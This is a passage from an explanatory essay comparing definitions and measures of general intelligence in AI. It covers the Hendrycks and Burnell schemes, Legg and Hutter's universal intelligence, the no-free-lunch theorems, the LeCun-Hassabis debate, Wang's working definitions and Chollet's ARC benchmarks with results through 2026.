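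*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, and as *p* approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. System B gets 90% whatever *p* is. System A gets 90% when *p* is 1, 81% when it is 0.5 and 0% when it is 0 or less. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

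Fourati is right that strength in one domain should not cancel out total failure in another, but these percentages are less reliable than they look. A single zero would reduce the overall score to zero for half the values of *p*, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the choice of number greatly affects the result. At *p* = 0, System A scores 63% if its zero is counted as one point out of 100, but 32% if it is counted as a thousandth of a point. A memory test probably could not distinguish between those two levels.

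The choice of domains also affects the total. Hendrycks and colleagues, who accept that other weightings would be reasonable, count memory storage and memory retrieval as separate domains. Merging them, which would leave nine equally weighted domains, would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists developed and tested for their own purposes, from later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests for machines. A century of research supports the model, but not the decision to give each domain ten points.

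### A profile instead of a score

Burnell and colleagues avoid the averaging problem by not combining the scores for their ten faculties. The faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

Testers would first give a system many tasks that isolate each faculty. They would keep the tasks private so that no developer could train a model on them, and an independent group would check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample would match the make-up of the population, except that everyone would have finished secondary school. For each of the ten faculties, the testers would calculate the percentage of these people the system beats. These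 percentages would form the system's profile.

System A would look terrible in such a profile if its zero fell in any one faculty, which seems correct. Burnell and colleagues say that a system scoring below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. They describe a system above the median in all ten as matching at least half of the sample, which understates its abilities. If people's scores on the ten faculties follow bell curves and correlate with each other at 0.5, roughly as mental tests do, only one person in eleven is above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024. A machine with this profile would therefore have more consistent abilities than the great majority of people.

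Any definition that refers to "human level" has a problem because people's abilities are uneven too. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people vary so much by culture, education and access to tools that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point. Burnell and colleagues partly address this by naming a population and reporting where a machine falls within it. The problem is greater for Hendrycks and colleagues, because their "well-educated adult" is fairly rare. They say that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, and that a college degree is not enough.

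The two schemes also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues call relying on a search engine or a very long input a "capability contortion", meaning that the system uses one strength to hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, although they admit that a memory test becomes a search test if the system can look up the answers. A model that writes notes to a file and rereads them the next day might fail on memory under the first scheme and do well under the second.

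So far the DeepMind scheme is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only of hypothetical systems and say good tests are still scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

### Perception counts, but movement may not

Both schemes count perception as part of general intelligence, but they disagree about movement. Under either scheme, a machine that cannot see properly is not AGI, however well it reasons.

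*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, including touch, smell, the sense of one's own body position and movement, and skilled physical movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities. If they had kept all 16 with equal weights, and GPT-5 had scored zero on those six, its total would have been about 36% instead of 57%.

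"A Definition of AGI" aims to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". This is a good reason to ignore a robot's weak motors but a weaker reason to ignore coordination, because a machine with an excellent hand still has to work out how to move it. The paper's tests include some movement anyway. The speed domain covers reacting quickly and moving a computer mouse, and one visual question involves choosing the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase.

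Burnell and colleagues do include motor control, which they define as controlling a body or robotic actuators, but they list it under generation with writing, speaking and operating a computer. They call averaging the tasks within each faculty the simplest approach. With that approach, excellent writing could make up for having no motor control, which would repeat the problem with System A within a single faculty. They mention touch and smell but leave them out of the detailed scheme because nobody knows how much they matter for intelligent behaviour.

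### Does g apply to machines?

The main objection to using these tests on machines is that *g* summarises differences among people, and machines may be built differently. A psychologist can learn a lot about someone from a few tests because their other abilities probably follow the same pattern, but a machine with a huge vocabulary might be unable to solve the simplest puzzle.

Machines' abilities do rise together on written tests, though people sometimes claim otherwise. Ilić and Gignac collected the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, well above the average for humans. A single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. Krakauer studied 19 major models and found a factor that accounted for 90% of the variation on five benchmarks.

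But that factor may exist only because newer models tend to be better at everything. Shoe size and vocabulary would correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen for a similar reason, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Krakauer checked this by subtracting the improvement expected from each model's release date, and the factor still accounted for 77%. The factor could also arise because companies train their models on much the same text and work to improve the same well-known scores. The pattern may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92% among eight models released up to March 2024 to 64% among four released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Four models are too few to establish a trend.

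Even in people, the statistic *g* does not prove that the brain has a single general ability. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests would correlate if each one drew on many small mental processes and shared some of them with other tests. Krakauer distinguishes the well-replicated statistic from its supposed cause, which psychologists still dispute.

Strong correlations among models are also compatible with a jagged profile, because the correlations compare models with each other and the profile compares a model with people. Every model could be far better at algebra than at counting objects, and the better models could still be better at both. An ability that all models lack would not appear in the correlations, because their scores would not differ. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for memory storage. Ilić and Gignac's tests also did not measure spatial ability, which is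 one reason they called what they found "artificial general ability" and avoided the term AGI. They also leave open whether the models have intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training. That distinction matters even more in François Chollet's definition of intelligence as the ability to learn new skills.

Hendrycks and colleagues can fairly reply that their score does not depend on machines having *g*. They use the human model as a checklist and test each ability separately because they do not assume that strength in one ability predicts strength in another. Their other reply compares intelligence to an engine whose horsepower is limited by its weakest parts. This reply is less successful, because an engine with no fuel pump produces no power, whereas their average would give it 90%.

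Burnell and colleagues concede that some parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and that machines will probably have abilities people lack. They call their list of faculties a starting point, and want experiments to test whether weakness in a particular faculty leads to failure at practical tasks. This answer is reasonable as long as people treat a machine's profile across these faculties as a description. The profile would be a poor basis for declaring that a machine had reached AGI, since nobody has yet done most of those experiments.

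A checklist drawn from factor analysis is also limited because the method can only find abilities in which people differ. If nearly every adult can do something equally well, such as telling a mug from a bowl, the scores hardly vary and no factor emerges. Both groups partly correct for this by adding tasks that are easy for people: Hendrycks and colleagues ask for descriptions of everyday pictures, and Burnell and colleagues call for tasks that are also hard for machines. To choose such tasks, researchers have to know where machines fail, which they cannot learn from studying *g*.

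## Intelligence defined as success in every environment, and whether any mind is general

Task lists and mental tests both take people as the standard, so abilities that people lack count for little. In 2007 Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name AGI, and his colleague Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without mentioning people. They wanted a single scale for flies, dogs, humans, chatbots and future machines.

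### From seventy definitions to one sentence

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Some are of little help, such as the psychologist Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Many of the others differ mainly in wording. They describe an agent, meaning anything that acts, in some environment, and associate intelligence with succeeding at a goal and adapting when the goal or the environment changes.

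Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They did not list learning or understanding separately, because an agent would need both to succeed so widely. McCarthy's definition, which is in their collection, also mentions achieving goals in the world, and their main addition to it was breadth.

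### The formula

To make the definition exact, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a kind of game in which an agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. Almost any task fits this pattern, including chess and driving.

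The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment |
| *E* | The set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| Σ | An instruction to add up the results for every μ in *E* |
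| *V*(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| *K*(μ) | The complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence (the letter is a Greek upsilon) |

The limit on total reward determines how much the future should count. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 and then earns 1 per turn. The first agent leads 90 to 36 after 100 turns but trails 900 to 936 after 1,000. With total reward limited to 1, how the environment spreads that fixed amount over time determines whether early or late success matters more.

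The environment's weight is 2^(−*K*(μ)). Legg and Hutter needed weights because there are infinitely many environments, and an average over an infinite list can't count every item equally. They based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, so simpler environments count for more, and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Intelligence tests reward the same preference for simplicity. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the rule 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58 for the fifth.

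### A specialist against a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3. A specialist earns the full reward in A and nothing in B or C, while a generalist earns half the reward in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
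| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.5** | **0.4375** |

The specialist scores higher, an odd result for a measure of breadth, because A has more weight than B and C together. If A instead had a complexity of 3 and C a complexity of 1, the specialist's score would fall to 0.125 and the generalist's would stay at 0.4375.

Real specialists are usually more like the second case. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, which earned a very high reward in chess and almost none elsewhere. Chess takes far more than three bits to describe. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, chess would have a weight of about 1 in 10³⁰¹, so even perfect play would add practically nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. The program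 follows the table 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it could pick up simple patterns in almost any environment.

The same weights mean that seeing and moving barely affect an agent's score. A busy street would presumably take an enormous program to describe, so an agent could fail at driving, walking and recognising faces and still score almost as high. Legg and Hutter accept that the human brain is quite specialised, because much of it processes information from the senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score as well as a human. Under this definition, the early automation of face recognition and Deep Blue's victory both brought almost no progress towards general intelligence.

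AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined mathematically, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but a program could get close to its score by storing a huge table of what AIXI would do in every situation that might arise early on. People who think intelligence depends on how a system works inside see such a table as a counterexample to the definition. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how the agent succeeds, because they wanted to describe a machine that succeeds in so many environments.

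### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on its programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the shortest program for chess could be a few bits long, and Deep Blue would then score highly for intelligence. To define *K*, Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. Any such machine can simulate any other using a translator program, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program by no more than the translator's length. Ten extra bits are negligible when the data fill a million. In the intelligence formula, however, ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the example above, changing the program lengths for A and C by two bits each was enough to reverse the ranking.

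In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter later proved how bad the problem can get. They construct an environment that gives an agent no reward forever if it starts with the same action as AIXI, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. They then choose a reference machine that puts nearly all the weight on this environment. AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, now scores close to 0, while any agent that starts differently scores close to 1.

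A second construction makes a stupid agent look clever. It uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent acts as some chosen program would, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. If this environment is given enough weight, the chosen program gets almost the highest possible score, even if it does nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

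Legg and Hutter anticipated part of this problem in 2007. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, but they admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to choose the right machine. In 2015, Leike and Hutter called the machines in their own proofs unnatural, but reported that the best-known attempt to define a natural one had failed. Requiring a short translator to some trusted machine doesn't help much, since someone still has to choose the trusted machine. A machine with a short translator in one direction can also still be rigged. One of Leike and Hutter's rigged machines needs only about ten extra bits to run ordinary programs, yet it makes AIXI follow the chosen program unless AIXI expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward from doing so.

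In practice, nobody would choose a machine that rewards doing nothing except to prove a point. A more realistic problem is that two sensible machines might rank two capable agents differently. If a language model did better in some environments and a person did better in others, the formula could not rank them until someone had chosen the machine.

### Complexity that nobody can compute

Even with the machine fixed, no program can calculate *K* for every environment. Finding the shortest program means ruling out all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell whether those still running will ever finish. So nobody can compute an agent's exact score.

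Legg and Hutter reply that they offered a definition, not a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so people run a limited set of tests. If those tests were the definition, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter think it is better to define the ideal and accept that tests only approximate it. This is a good reply, and it applies to benchmarks too, since a developer can fit a system to any fixed list of tasks.

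They also suggest how an approximate test could work. Testers would generate random programs, use each one as an environment, and give the shorter programs more weight. They would replace *K* with a computable measure that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test did something similar for letter series. An easy question, with a calculated complexity of 9, is what follows a, d, g, j (the answer is m). A harder one, with a complexity of 14, is what follows c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (the answer is d). The test gave plausible results when people took it, but it only required them to spot patterns, not to act.

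### Why should simple environments count for more?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but reject weighting those environments by simplicity. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true than complex ones. They also find "simplicity" vague and point out that the universe contains both simple and complex things, such as particles and galaxies, or cells and mammals. Computer scientists have practical reasons to prefer simple models, such as that they can run faster, but those reasons do not show that the world is simple.

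Legg and Hutter defend Occam's razor partly on the grounds that people generally consider it rational to prefer the simplest hypothesis, and that intelligence tests assume as much. Dominitz and Manski would not accept an appeal to common opinion. Legg and Hutter's mathematical argument is harder to dismiss. The weights of infinitely many environments can add up to a finite number only if they shrink towards zero, so any weighting must favour some environments over others. But that does not explain why the weight should halve with each additional bit, or why the test should include toy environments that no real agent will ever face. Someone who wants to know how well a machine would do on Earth has a good reason to weight environments by how often they occur here.

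### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Some critics make the more basic objection that general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They rely on the no-free-lunch theorems, the best-known version of which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, these theorems prove that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. In an essay that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, the AI researcher François Chollet took this to mean that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence".

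A small example shows how the theorems work. A lamp flashes red or green three times, and a learner who has seen the first two flashes has to predict the third. Of the eight possible sequences, two start with red, red, and one of those ends in red while the other ends in green. Whether a learner expects the pattern to continue or to break, the prediction is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same holds for every other start, so if all eight sequences are equally likely, the first two flashes don't help and every method is right half the time.

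The theorems therefore show that every learner needs assumptions about what the world is like, but some assumptions can still be better than others in the actual world, where lamps usually follow some pattern. Legg and Hutter point out that the theorems don't apply to their measure, because it doesn't give all environments equal weight. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that the built-in preferences of neural networks suit that structure well.

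A useful general intelligence also doesn't have to succeed everywhere. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an essay by a writer otherwise sceptical of the idea, calls the theorems uninteresting in themselves because success in most environments would be enough. Its main concern is that generalising might be very hard, for reasons no theorem has yet captured. That is possible, but only evidence about how far particular minds and machines can generalise could settle it.

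### LeCun against Hassabis

The most public argument about whether any mind is general took place in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the 2015 review of neural networks, had disliked the term AGI for some time. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called it a misnomer because human intelligence is quite specialised, and said that his team at Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence". He now went further, saying on a podcast that people only think of themselves as general and that this is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His main example was chess. "We suck," he said, because human brains lack the memory to search through many possible moves.

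Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains and large AI models come close to this. He also found it amazing that people could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

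LeCun's chess example shows that people play far below the best possible level, but generality depends on breadth rather than level of skill. The generalist in the worked example never earns more than half the reward in any environment, yet it is still the more general of the two agents. People would be specialised in the relevant sense only if there were many kinds of task that they could hardly learn at all. LeCun could point to some, such as searching millions of positions or navigating by echoes as bats do, though people have built machines that do both.

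Hassabis's appeal to theory also has a weakness. An ordinary laptop can run any program too, given enough time and memory, and nobody considers a laptop generally intelligent. A generally intelligent system must be able to find the right program for itself by learning, which the ability to run every program does not guarantee. His remark about hunter-gatherers is better evidence because it concerns what people have actually learned to do.

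### Should machines specialise?

Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues set out the case in full in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people who call humans general define "general" by what humans can do, so humans fit the definition. Even if the brain could in principle compute anything, they write, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and people cannot perceive the blind spots this leaves.

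Goldfeder and colleagues say that a definition of AGI should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that every popular one fails. They call the "well-educated adult" standard of Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because it uses the word "general" for something limited to humans. They think OpenAI's definition is impossible to assess, since the list of valuable tasks keeps growing. They reject Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as infeasible because no finite machine could do well in all computable environments. This last criticism is mistaken, since Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top.

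They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead. A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns something new, which is close to Chollet's later definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. They do not specify what makes a task useful.

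Goldfeder and colleagues argue against generality, but their own goal of learning to beat people at anything people can do is at least as broad as most of what others call AGI. They also reject other definitions for being limited to useful tasks. Their disagreement with Hassabis about humans seems to be largely about the word "general". Both sides agree that people cannot learn everything but can learn a great deal that evolution never prepared them for.

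Goldfeder and colleagues make one claim that evidence could settle, which is that specialised machines will beat general ones. They want one AI to fold proteins and a different one to fold laundry. One of their arguments is that a limited supply of energy, spread over more tasks, leaves less for each. They cite AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, and language models that send each query to a specialised part of the network. However, the energy argument assumes that tasks compete, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks have something in common. GPT-6 Astra does very well at research-level mathematics without being a specialised mathematics program. A model with specialised parts is still one model to its user, so its success does not show that people should build separate machines.

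### Generality as a matter of degree

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, and their case depends on the concept of general intelligence. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer yes. A peregrine falcon dives through the air at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface of the sea. Neither could survive in the other's environment, but people have built machines that fly faster than the falcon and go deeper than the whale. Evolution did not give people instincts for flying or deep diving, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people have some broader ability to solve problems.

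They agree with LeCun that this ability isn't universal, and also use chess as their example. But they think generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue could not play draughts. AlphaGo was a different kind of system, and a variant of its method later broke records in chess and did very well at Atari video games. It still could not fetch milk from a shop, but it was more general than Deep Blue.

To explain the difference, they describe two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can get to places she has never been, avoid the rush hour, and perhaps even design the streets of another town. They therefore suggest judging generality by how much a system can learn rather than how much it already knows.

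Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't turn this into a formal definition. They know of Legg and Hutter's formula, but say nobody has a mature theory of generality and they cannot quantify the range of environments. Leike and Hutter's results help to explain why that is so difficult. Still, a concept can be useful before anyone has made it exact. The Astral Codex Ten post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares intelligence with strength. People understand the claim that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than the blogger's grandmother. It means Tyson would win at lifting weights, using a weight machine and many similar things, and it does not require a mysterious essence of strength.

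The comparison works well when one agent is better at nearly everything, as people are compared with mice, but less well when two agents have very different strengths. If Tyson could lift more but the grandmother could carry a load further, neither would be clearly stronger. Comparisons between people and current AI systems often have this problem, so "general intelligence" can be a meaningful term even when it is unclear whether a particular machine has it.

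### Working without a single definition

One response is to let researchers choose a definition for each project, as long as they choose carefully. The AI researcher Pei Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions, which describe how people use a word, from working definitions, which set a goal for research. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang judges working definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good one stays close to the word's ordinary meaning, draws an exact boundary, gives researchers useful guidance, and is simple.

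These criteria conflict. Legg and Hutter's formula is simple, and it is exact once someone chooses a reference machine. But it departs from ordinary usage by leaving open whether humans would score well, and engineers cannot calculate it. The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to what people mean by intelligence and give engineers clear targets, but they are far from simple. Wang accepts that researchers will weigh the criteria differently, so they can use the criteria to reject a bad definition but not to choose a single best one.

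Wang also sorts definitions into five types, according to how a machine has to resemble a person. Most of the definitions discussed so far fit one of them:

| Type | What the machine must share with people | Example | Wang's main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The workings of the brain | Brain simulation | Too tied to humans |
| Behaviour | Outward behaviour | The Turing test | Human behaviour also depends on biology and culture |
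| Capability | Solutions to certain problems | OpenAI's charter | No clear reason why these problems need intelligence |
| Function | Abilities such as learning and planning | The ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues | Separately built functions may not fit together |
| Principle | A general way of turning experience into action | Legg and Hutter's formula | Many researchers doubt that such a principle exists |

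Wang argues that these require different design decisions and that progress on one need not be progress on another, so they are not parts of one whole or different ways to reach the same goal. The Turing test results support this, since giving GPT-4.5 a persona made it more convincing but no more capable.

Wang prefers to define intelligence by a principle, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". On this view, a machine with unlimited time that tried every possibility would not be intelligent. Legg and Hutter had already objected to definitions of this kind. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter would measure efficiency separately. Both positions are coherent, and Wang's approach allows both to guide research, as long as nobody compares results from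 the two as if they measured the same thing.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should give up AGI as a shared goal. They identify six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same term and assume they want the same thing. Another is presuming that goals are neutral, when choosing what machines should do depends partly on values. They recommend setting specific engineering and societal goals, pursuing several approaches instead of one, and giving more disciplines and communities a say in choosing the goals.

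Specific goals avoid disputes over what counts as AGI, as do the dates in OpenAI's new agreement with Microsoft. But engineers could meet each goal on a list with a separate narrow system. Anyone who wants to know whether a machine could handle a task not on the list still has to ask about generality, whatever they call it.

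## Intelligence defined as the ability to learn new skills

One way to test whether a machine could handle tasks that are not on any list is to measure how efficiently it learns unfamiliar ones. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as this efficiency in learning new skills. He suggested that AI researchers may have produced only narrow systems because they had been able to define their goal precisely only for narrow tasks. If so, a precise definition of general intelligence and a matching test would give engineers a clear goal.

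### How to buy a skill

A developer who knows the task in advance can build a program that performs it at almost any level of skill but isn't intelligent. One way is to write human knowledge into the program, as the makers of Deep Blue did. If an engineer studies a question from an intelligence test and writes a program that answers it, Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineer, not to the program.

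The other way is to use enormous amounts of data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a table of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar entry and copies the move. With enough recorded play, this program could master any video game, but it would fail in a situation unlike any in its table. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had a similar weakness. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. But it could play only a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

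A person's skill at chess is evidence of wider abilities, as is a rat's success in McCarthy's maze, but a program's skill at chess is not. For this reason, Chollet does not think the AI effect is unfair to machines. He attributes the intelligence behind a chess program to the researchers who made it.

### Two learners with the same score

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, which he calls the scope. Any measurement must account for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks, which depends on how new the final test situations are to the system.

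Suppose Ann and Bob learn an unfamiliar card game, and both end up winning 70% of their games against the same opponent. Ann practised for 10 games and Bob for 1,000. They would score the same on a test of skill, but Ann needed a hundredth of the experience, so she is the more intelligent of the two at this game. This conclusion would not follow if Ann had grown up playing a similar game, because she would have started with more knowledge. It would also not follow if the final test repeated hands from her practice games, since she might have memorised them. The comparison also covers only one card game, and Ann might be much slower than Bob at learning other skills, such as cooking.

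In the formal version, an "intelligent system" produces a "skill program", which performs the task. For a neural network that plays a game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. A face recogniser whose weights no longer change is also only a skill program, however accurate it is. Chollet's mathematics, like Legg and Hutter's formula, uses the lengths of computer programs, so nobody can calculate an exact score with it either.

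Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet thinks a single scale for all possible minds is a mistake. He would measure machines over the range of tasks that matter to people, because that is the only range anyone knows how to assess. He agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is specialised, but gives better examples than chess. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than they would by always going to the farthest remaining point. They fit flat shapes together easily and solid ones with more trouble, but effectively can't fit four-dimensional ones together.

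*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence, but reasonably doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. An experienced doctor, for instance, may judge a difficult case far better than a quick student, and many people would call that judgement intelligent. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for building and testing machines, not that it is the "one true" definition.

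### What an ARC puzzle requires

The same 2019 paper introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet tried to limit the knowledge the test requires to what psychologists think people are born with. This includes basic geometry and the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small collections can be counted. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things.

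A simple puzzle might start with an example pair of grids. The input grid has three blue shapes on a black background, and in the output grid the leftmost shape has turned red. That shape is also the largest, so the rule could be about position or size. In the second example, the largest shape is on the right and turns red, which rules out position. In the third, the largest shape turns red although it is not the tallest, which rules out height. The solver then gets a new input grid with five shapes and has to produce the whole output grid, with the largest shape in red. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers does not help, and three examples are far too few to train a neural network in the usual way.

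The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the test. It describes three versions in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026):

| Version | What the solver does | What it was meant to add |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Works out a rule from a few pairs of grids, which takes a person about 30 seconds | Learning from very little data |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Solves harder puzzles of the same kind, which take about 300 seconds | Reasoning in several steps, with rules that interact |
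| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Plays an unfamiliar game without instructions | Exploring, working out the goal, and planning |

AI systems took about five years to score well on the first version, released in 2019. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI released results for o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. ARC Prize now accepts that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, but says that language models without this reasoning still do badly on the first version.

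ARC-AGI-2 remained hard for AI systems for less than two years. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. A year later, the winner scored 91.25%.

The foundation suspects that the leading models' scores on both versions come partly from training on similar puzzles, whether or not their makers intended this. A company can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the colours by ARC's numbering, with green as 3 and magenta as 6, although neither ARC nor the numbering appeared in the prompt. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC material, but it does not show how much of the score came from that.

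### A game with no rules or goal

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 110 of which are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press each key to see what moves, notice that they lose a life when they touch a certain shape, guess that another shape is the exit, and plan a path to it. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

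The score depends on how few actions a system needs compared with people. For each level, *ARC-AGI-3* divides the human number of actions by the system's and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so a system that matches people on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40% for the game. Only actions in the game count, so time spent thinking between them doesn't affect the score.

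The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person would score 100%. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation could include it if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average participant scored 48% on the public games. Human level therefore depends on which people are used for comparison, as it does for the "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues.

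The test also leaves out most of perception and movement. Its designers made the games turn-based to test reasoning, and the models receive each grid as text instead of looking at a screen. A high score is therefore not evidence that a model can interpret a visual scene.

### Results from March to December 2026

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. The low score surprised OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

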